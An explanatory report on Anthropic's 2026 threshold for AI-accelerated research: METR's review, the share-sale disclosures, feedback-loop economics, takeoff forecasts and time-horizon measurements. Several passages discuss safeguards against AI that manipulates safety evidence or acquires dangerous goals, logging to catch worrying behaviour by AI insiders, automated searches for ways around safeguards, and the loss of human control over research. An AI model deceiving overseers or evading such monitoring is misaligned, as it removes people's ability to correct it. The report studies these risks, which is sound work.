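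Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the pace of progress with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic therefore points out that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress.

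Anthropic rewrote this definition in July to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. In such a case, progress could be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before. The company excluded these cases because the slowdown might go on cancelling out AI's help. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Its June essay had used "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly, only for AI that builds its successor fully autonomously.

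### What Anthropic must do once it crosses

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

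Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. To reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", it will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It will also assess its models' behaviour systematically and build an internal team or method that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme. It had already built a version of this last item, an automated system, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October. The company compared the system with bounties for its biological weapons safeguards.

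The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models did not pick up dangerous goals in training. The second argument would have to allow for the possibility that AI had manipulated the evidence, since AI might by then be doing much of the safety research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

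Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it, the company must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can. It makes a similar promise if all competitors at this capability level can make that case. Neither promise requires a delay if rivals are close behind and have not made such a case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

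Anthropic's firmest new duty is to have at least one external reviewer examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. Reviewers receive a nearly complete text and must comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody doing the review may be related to, living with or in a relationship with anyone who works there. This answers part of Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties, although ordinary friendships would still be allowed. Reviewers would still be unable to disclose confidential information, so readers of a compulsory review might see no more evidence than METR could publish in November.

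### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and covered its models as of 15 July. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, noted that it did so "with noticeably less conviction". The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* said capabilities were growing faster than a linear trend, but Anthropic did not think the growth amounted to a doubling.

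In the public version, Anthropic said it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it believed its models had since become "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In November, METR reached much the same view of the timing.

Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a sentence that would have changed many readers' understanding of the public version.

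METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the private version's numbers for one leading indicator, a figure Brinsa also reports. That is 1.5% below 2, a negligible difference given that METR's own benchmark estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate, and Anthropic had some reason to stay below 2 because it suspected the estimate was too high. But a reader could as easily take that wording to mean 1.3 as 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

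In its companion review of 5 November, METR judged that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, so "plausible" here meant a serious possibility that most of them considered less likely than not.

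### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale, that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding it. The company told TechCrunch the same thing, according to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026).

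Cotra disagreed on 6 November. After reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". She had not seen the unredacted version, so she relied on METR's published conclusions.

Four days later Anthropic amended the filing again. According to Zinner, it had now determined it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and the general pace of its progress, not anything it had seen in current models. It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. Zinner compared the three versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so one of the company's more important safety decisions first appeared as a revised paragraph in a long financial document.

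The day before, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because this one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The difference may affect what Anthropic has to do. The duty to obtain outside review applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and by Anthropic's account no current model has. The promise to delay development also covers models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", so it could apply sooner, but only if there is clear evidence that rivals are not close.

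Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. It did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the determination. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

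Acting on expectations makes sense because test scores lag behind the research, so a company that waited for a clear doubling in its scores would decide well after the research had sped up. However, the policy sets no time limit on "expect". In August Anthropic already thought it plausible that it had passed a doubling, and its models were improving quickly, so perhaps it could already have expected to cross the threshold. In September it still reported no sustained doubling due to AI, though Mowshowitz puts the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card at a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The date of the determination therefore depended partly on when Anthropic chose to rely on its forecasts.

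### Was the measured pace already enough?

Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has met the threshold, but for different reasons. Whether Cotra was right about the evidence available in October depends on what the new pace should be compared with.

METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy calls for using the fastest extended pace, which would be at least as high as the average over the same period. METR's chart shows about 29 points a year recently and about 15 before. If Anthropic's best run of three generations had reached 18 points a year, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has not published a comparison with its fastest pace. Using that baseline also helps keep a slow stretch before late 2025 from exaggerating the later speedup.

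METR's baseline could instead make the acceleration look too small, because it includes most of 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code. If AI was contributing significantly by then, the pace without it was lower than the baseline and the acceleration since has been greater.

The policy also compares Anthropic's progress with the pace it would expect today if AI were not contributing. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, which implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. An overall pace of 2 times the old one would therefore be about 1.67 times the pace without AI. At the same 80% share, overall progress would have to reach about 2.67 times the old pace to be double the pace without AI. This is possible, since METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 3, but it isn't the central estimate. The main text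 of Cotra's essay leaves this comparison out of its summary of the policy and mentions only the fastest earlier pace.

The baseline could also be much higher than any of these. Anthropic attributed the speedup of 2025 to factors other than AI, and in April it credited the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. By then, the AECI had been rising 1.86 times as fast since Opus 4.5 as it had before. If Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview count as three generations built without significant help from AI, their pace becomes the baseline, and progress since then has been far less than twice that pace. The same would follow if nostalgebraist is right that the late adoption of reinforcement learning caused the speedup.

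This reading is hard to defend. Heavy users of Claude were reporting twice the output in November 2025, and Anthropic's engineers were merging about 2.5 times as much code per person as before, which few people would call an insignificant contribution. But the reading does show how much the threshold depends on judgements that only Anthropic has the records to make. If a company attributes its early gains to its own researchers, AI must later achieve more to meet the threshold.

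Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the policy's purpose, since progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason. METR's central estimates fall somewhat short of the policy's literal threshold, which fits how most of the researchers leaned about July. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.7 from 2.

### How much proof of AI's role the policy demands

Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of a doubling. It could do so even though METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus about it. Someone who saw only a 40% chance that AI was the main cause could still call that plausible.

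Critics of METR's 80% guess would therefore need to do more than offer another explanation. Even if nostalgebraist's account were more likely than METR's, AI's role could still be plausible. That account casts doubt on the finding mainly through the baseline, as discussed above.

A low standard of proof suits an early warning. The cause of a speedup may become clear only after years of further progress, and if AI is the cause, the safeguards would be needed during those years. A false alarm would require Anthropic to do some security research and undergo an outside review, most of which it plans to do anyway. This argument would be weaker if crossing the threshold forced the company to stop.

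The last part of the condition is stricter, because it must seem likely, not merely plausible, that continuing the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which helps but doesn't show that the pace will rise. A one-time, lasting increase in speed, which is roughly what nostalgebraist sees in the public scores, would not satisfy this part even if AI had caused it.

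### Why people can still be in charge

Anthropic can cross this threshold without handing any decisions to its models, because the acceleration route measures how fast the models improve, not who chooses the experiments. In June, METR (2026) gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But a researcher can make those choices for the model and still benefit from how quickly it does the rest.

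Anthropic reported in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff either. A model could also cross the threshold by being capable of replacing the staff, yet not accelerate research, if it could do all their work but only at five times the cost and no greater speed.

The acceleration route is relevant to human control, meaning people's ability to notice and correct problems. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that it might see so little of some of its own processes that people would struggle to understand and control them. The planned "eyes on everything" logs are a response to this, but they would also increase the company's dependence on AI, because people could not read that many logs and would rely on a model to find the parts to check.

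### Calls to stop self-improving AI

Critics objected more to Anthropic's willingness to approach the threshold than to how it defined it. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

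The share-sale documents give some support to the accusation of racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's defence, which it also gave for rewriting its policy, is that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with that defence but leaves Anthropic free to continue until the others agree.

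US Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a broad bill against superintelligent AI in September. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to a Reason article that month on the Sanders bill.

Such a ban would need a definition that the companies have not agreed on. A ban based on Amodei's broad definition, AI's growing ability to help build the next generation, would prohibit much of what Anthropic's engineers do every day, while one based on the strict definition in the company's June essay would prohibit nothing that anyone is known to have done. Lawmakers could use a rate of progress instead, as Anthropic did, but an inspector would then need the scores of unreleased models, the records of computing power and an agreed baseline, all of which are currently held by the company being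 inspected.

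## November 2026: whether the speedup will feed on itself

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra explained how doubling the pace of progress might lead to even faster progress. Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models. If that keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's findings suggest that this loop is stronger than most forecasters had assumed. They don't show that it can sustain itself, because a much weaker loop could also double the pace of progress without increasing it further.

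### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all of a company's accumulated compute multipliers (algorithmic gains in training efficiency). If a company trains its next model with three times as much compute, and better algorithms make training twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1, with extra training compute and better algorithms each supplying half. METR was fairly confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so compute still supplies 0.5. For the total to reach 2, algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, they must go from 0.67 to 1.67, which is 2.5 times as much.

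Cotra's model of discovery is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and it gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

rate of discovery = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute keeps growing as it did before, multiplying discoveries by some factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Cotra widens her range for the increase in discoveries to between 2 and 3 times, because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. She therefore estimates that 4 to 9 times as much labour is needed. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the inputs.

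| Pace compared with the old rate | AI's share of the increase | Algorithms' share of past progress | Growth of multipliers compared with before | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | half | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2 | all | two thirds | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 80% | half | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 1.3 | all | half | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 | all | half | 5 times | 25 times |

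METR would not have been surprised by a true pace of 1.3 or 3, so its evidence is compatible with anything from a modest uplift to an enormous one. The 80% row also slightly overstates AI's contribution. If other causes are still adding to Anthropic's pace, they have already raised the growth of multipliers to 1.4 times the old rate, and AI only has to raise it from there to 3 times the old rate, which takes 4.6 times the labour.

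The equal weights matter just as much. Redwood Research thought the exponent on labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Tripling the rate of discovery would take about 39 times as much labour at 0.3 and about 5 times as much at 0.7.

Cotra then raises her figure to about 10, in the strict sense of researchers doing everything ten times as fast. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and hiring has not sped up to compensate, so the uplift needed today is larger than it was when the acceleration began. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people.

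### Checking the figure against the staff

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its internal models made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra says fits her figure surprisingly well. The match is weak evidence, because her calculation can produce a wide range of answers. Staff may also have been reporting how much faster they finish tasks, as METR suspected of an earlier poll. In METR's survey of technical workers, the gain in value was about half to two thirds of the gain in speed. Applying that ratio to 12 gives an uplift of roughly 6 to 8. The correction is crude, but the result is still within Cotra's first range and far above the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed in April.

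Better evidence is starting to appear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run as fast as possible. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, participants didn't have to imagine working without AI. They also didn't have to give it up for the trial, a requirement that had become a serious obstacle to running such studies.

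The pilot can't confirm a tenfold uplift, since it compared two models with each other, not with an unaided person. It also used a task with an automatic score, where AI does best. But it does make a large cumulative uplift more plausible, because four successive improvements of 1.8 times would multiply to about 10.5. However, those gains may well not carry over to the rest of a researcher's work.

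### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Even a large uplift today may not keep growing. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links that can be judged separately: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026), the paper behind Whitfill and Cunningham's July note, shows that the general condition for acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%.

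A simple version, with computing power held fixed, needs three numbers:

- a is the percentage by which research labour rises when algorithms become 1% better.
- b is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. In Cotra's model it is 0.5.
- c measures how slowly ideas run out. If effort rises by 1% and stays there, progress speeds up at first, and has slowed to its old pace by the time algorithms are c% better.

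If a × b × c is greater than 1, each improvement arrives sooner than the last and the loop accelerates by itself. If the product is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before, and progress on fixed computing power slows. If b is 0.5 and c is 1, for example, the loop accelerates only if a exceeds 2, meaning that doubling the efficiency of algorithms more than quadruples the supply of research labour.

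A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference while staff and computing power keep growing independently of it. Suppose the product is p. An improvement that people would have made anyway leads to a second one p times as large, which leads to a third p² times as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1 + p + p² + …, or 1 / (1 − p). At p = 2/3 the total is 3, which is the tripling in the growth of multipliers needed to double the overall pace in the half-and-half case. So a loop with only two thirds of the strength it needs to sustain itself could take Anthropic to twice its old pace and hold it there.

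The important question is whether the loop is getting stronger, and by how much. In September, Wu and the other economists made a rough calculation from the data then available and concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be strengthening.

METR's assessment came out two months later, and Davidson raised his estimates of all three links in response. He raised the first the most, because Anthropic's models had gained only about two years' worth of progress on the capability index in the period, much less than he would have expected such a large increase in research labour to require. He raised the other two only slightly and concluded that the outcome "could still go either way".

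Davidson also points out that if Claude contributed little to the speedup, the same research effort must have begun to yield more, which would make the last link stronger. The exception is if Anthropic had been adding staff or experiment compute much faster than before. But the higher yield may be temporary. If reinforcement learning opened up a batch of easy gains, as nostalgebraist's explanation suggests, c was high while those gains were available and will fall as researchers use them up.

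### Running short of experiments

A researcher who works ten times faster on the same chips has a tenth as much computing power for each idea. In Cotra's formula, this reduces the benefit of extra labour without limiting how large it can grow. If ideas and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, b shrinks as labour becomes abundant, and a feedback loop that starts above the threshold can fall below it.

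Past data do not show which is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute. Two versions of their model, fitted to the same companies, gave divergent results.

METR's finding gives a little evidence about whether compute will limit progress. In a first version of his analysis, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that it ruled out strong bottleneck views, on which faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute growth speeds up too. Six days later, he wrote that it counted only against the most extreme of those views and did not test the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. He also raised the possibility that many algorithmic improvements work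 only at larger scales of training, in which case researchers could not find them without ever larger training runs, however fast they thought.

Even the small update assumes that experiment compute had not sped up along with labour. METR was confident about training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The reduction follows roughly from Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli uses. Labour has an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

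Tadepalli's argument also removes the reason for squaring the speedup in Cotra's calculation. If experiment compute rises in proportion to labour, tripling the rate of discovery takes only three times the labour, not nine. The staff's estimate of 12 would then look much too high.

The incentive is real, though only Anthropic's records can show exactly how much experiment compute the company added. If Tadepalli is right, the loop depends partly on buying more chips, which takes money and time, so the full loop can't run on a fixed stock of hardware. Tadepalli concludes from this that the result favours rules restricting the compute companies use for research.

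### Running short of ideas

There is some historical support for the view that ideas will last. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's analysis, compared the rate of improvement in AI software with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, measured by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster than the effort had grown, so c was probably above 1. In Forethought's model, that is enough for progress to accelerate once AI fully automates the research, and the first systems able to do so could produce much better ones within months.

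But those human researchers also had more computing power every year, so counting only people credits them with some of the progress that came from the added computing power. Forethought itself treats fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to the result.

Past averages may also be a poor guide to the kind of idea AI finds. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples but reaches only the lower branches, since many researchers report that agents find only the easy improvements. The robot quickly picks the low apples, including some that people would have picked the next year, so the harvest rises sharply for a while. The robot can't reach the high apples that are left, so the pace drops back.

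Easy improvements run out, but each new Claude model can make some that earlier models could not. Some that are easy in 2026 were beyond any model in 2025. Whether the speedup feeds on itself depends on whether the models' abilities grow faster than they use up the improvements within their reach. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that such improvements remain, but Anthropic withheld the estimates that might show how many.

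### Judgement as the last human part

So far AI has taken over execution much faster than judgement, and the gains from automating execution alone can run out. If judgement used to take 10% of a researcher's week and AI never helps with it, Amdahl's law limits their output to ten times what it was. By Cotra's formula, ten times the labour produces about 3.2 times the discoveries, which makes overall progress about 2.1 times as fast in the half-and-half case.

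That is almost exactly the pace METR estimated. An uplift of about 10 could therefore be the start of an explosion, or it could already provide nearly all the speedup that automating execution can deliver. In the second case, *a* would fall toward zero as researchers approached that limit, and Anthropic would keep its doubled pace but gain little more from better coding agents.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats this as the central issue. Its model separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less because compute for experiments runs short. Better taste partly makes up for the shortage, since a researcher who chooses well learns more from the same number of experiments. In the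 fastest simulations, improving taste is enough by itself to make each doubling of capability arrive sooner than the last, which happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In other simulations, the acceleration fades until more compute is available.

There is less evidence on taste than on coding. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In June, METR reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had sometimes misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks and had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended task.

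AI may still learn this kind of judgement. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Claude's suggestions improved in cases where Anthropic's researchers had gone wrong, and each researcher's choices now leave a record that a company could train on. But the loop's strength over the next year depends on how quickly AI judgement improves, and benchmarks of well-specified tasks measure that poorly. Wu and the other economists make a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might keep improving on AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other economically valuable work, so even runaway progress on the benchmarks might not produce a system that is superhuman at everything.

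### The forecasts

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the speedup compounding. She expects that researchers, who now do what used to be a year's work in about a month, will need less and less time as the models improve. She calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure behind it very uncertain, and she worked only from METR's published text. Still, she considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

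Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's own automation figures to project that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This method avoids the uncertainty of estimating labour automation from benchmark scores. But the figures count tasks without weighting them by importance, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. If so, extending the trend from easier tasks would predict full automation too early.

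The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more than anyone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, by METR's estimates, AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All the authors now expect AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

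They used several methods:

| Method | When AI makes human researchers obsolete |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation figures | late 2027 |
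| Extending staff members' reports of their own uplift | mid-2028 |

The methods behind these similar dates share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate of the pace or on figures that Anthropic's staff supplied, so an error in either would change several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues also could not say with confidence why their old model had been wrong. In December 2025 the same group had moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because it changed how it modelled automation. Its forecasts have moved by years in both directions within twelve months, so their error bars should be wide.

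The straight-line methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, yet they still project that AI will take over the research at Anthropic within about two years. Progress at twice the old pace would be enough, so this could happen without the speedup ever becoming self-sustaining. In his first version, Davidson estimated that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if the pace then stopped increasing, and he added that "we can't handle that".

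Zvi Mowshowitz's own forecast is more cautious than the naive extrapolation he described on 9 November, which put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. On 18 November, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development. He thought forecasts were moving in the right direction, toward earlier dates, but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

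Ryan Greenblatt had earlier expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. By the formula in Greenblatt's April essay for Redwood Research, that corresponds to researchers working about 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A twofold speedup would require them to work 5.3 times as fast, which is more than the fourfold uplift that would have cut Greenblatt's median forecast for fully automated coding to about 1.3 years. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modelling for her post. Anyone who accepts both Cotra's arithmetic and the April essay's reasoning should now expect automated coding within a year or two, although Tadepalli's objection would weaken the case considerably.

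Mowshowitz warns that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration lead to dramatic differences in dates. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. At that constant pace, ten such steps would take five years. If each step after the first took 30% less time than the one before, the ten would take about 19 months, and if each took 10% less, a little over three years. If each took 10% longer because ideas were running out, they would take eight years.

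## August to December 2026: evidence from outside Anthropic on AI working without supervision

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports METR's finding that AI can do long technical tasks unaided while people still choose the work. It is much less clear that research has sped up elsewhere. By November, public models could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. But in August METR found no acceleration in the public record of algorithmic improvements, and in October Google reported no significant speedup in its own research. None of this evidence was subject to Anthropic's redactions, though the figures from Google and OpenAI are also self-reported.

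### Twenty-seven hours of checkable work

On 20 November METR updated its results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour on the tasks METR used then. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

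To measure a horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result measures task difficulty, not how long a model can safely be left alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the people it times are new to each project, so someone who knew the code well would need less than 27 hours.

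On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task. A researcher who knows which tasks the model always succeeds on can hand those over without supervision, but otherwise has to check everything.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is only slightly shorter than the 131 days METR (2026) estimated in January for models since 2023. Horizons are growing about 20% faster than that estimate, which is far from the doubled pace at Anthropic. But METR had revised its set of tasks for the January estimate, and the doubling time on the previous set was 165 days. A 20% change is hard to interpret when changing the tasks moved the estimate by more than the difference between January and November.

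### Why the measurements are getting worse

Saturation makes time horizons less precise too. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in the spring, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew her forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. She had made it less than two months earlier, but because of the Opus 4.6 result she now thought it was much too low. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast, but the new tasks are harder, so the two figures may not be comparable.

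Longer tasks would help, but METR needs people to do them first. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour. Some will fail, and METR has to use estimates for tasks nobody finishes.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for this uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every task in the same proportion does not change the trend. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional,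 and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to rule this out.

A steady doubling time can also hide a change in how fast ability improves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If horizons doubled at the same rate throughout, underlying ability must have improved faster in the later period.

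### Tasks without an answer key

METR also tried tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but from a much lower level. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

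The failure at designing tests is closely related to the question METR faced at Anthropic. AI research routinely involves deciding what to measure and recognising whether anyone would learn something new from the result. A model that can't do this can't be left to run the research, even if it can write a 27-hour program on request.

A checkable task has a set goal, and the model can often measure its progress towards it. Success shows that the model can plan, recover from mistakes and choose between methods, which takes judgement, but within a fixed problem. Someone choosing a research direction has to guess which problem is worth months of work, and may not learn for a long time whether the guess was right.

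There is some evidence that AI can learn to make such guesses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But someone had already written down the two ideas and chosen the benchmarks, so the experiment tested a checkable form of research taste without testing whether AI could come up with the ideas.

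The recent acceleration may also be limited to work whose results can be checked. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, which tested models on unusual machine-learning problems without access to external tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

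Good execution can partly make up for poor choices, however, by letting a laboratory test many more ideas, except in the largest training runs.

### Have public discoveries sped up?

If AI were greatly accelerating research, new results might be appearing faster in public too. METR's *Q* (2026), a note from 14 August, gathers records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms and looks for a change in pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR checked their work but expected some mistakes to remain. It set up the collection so that it could keep updating the records.

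Security showed the sharpest change. The last column below adjusts for the part of 2026 that had passed.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, by date of count | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

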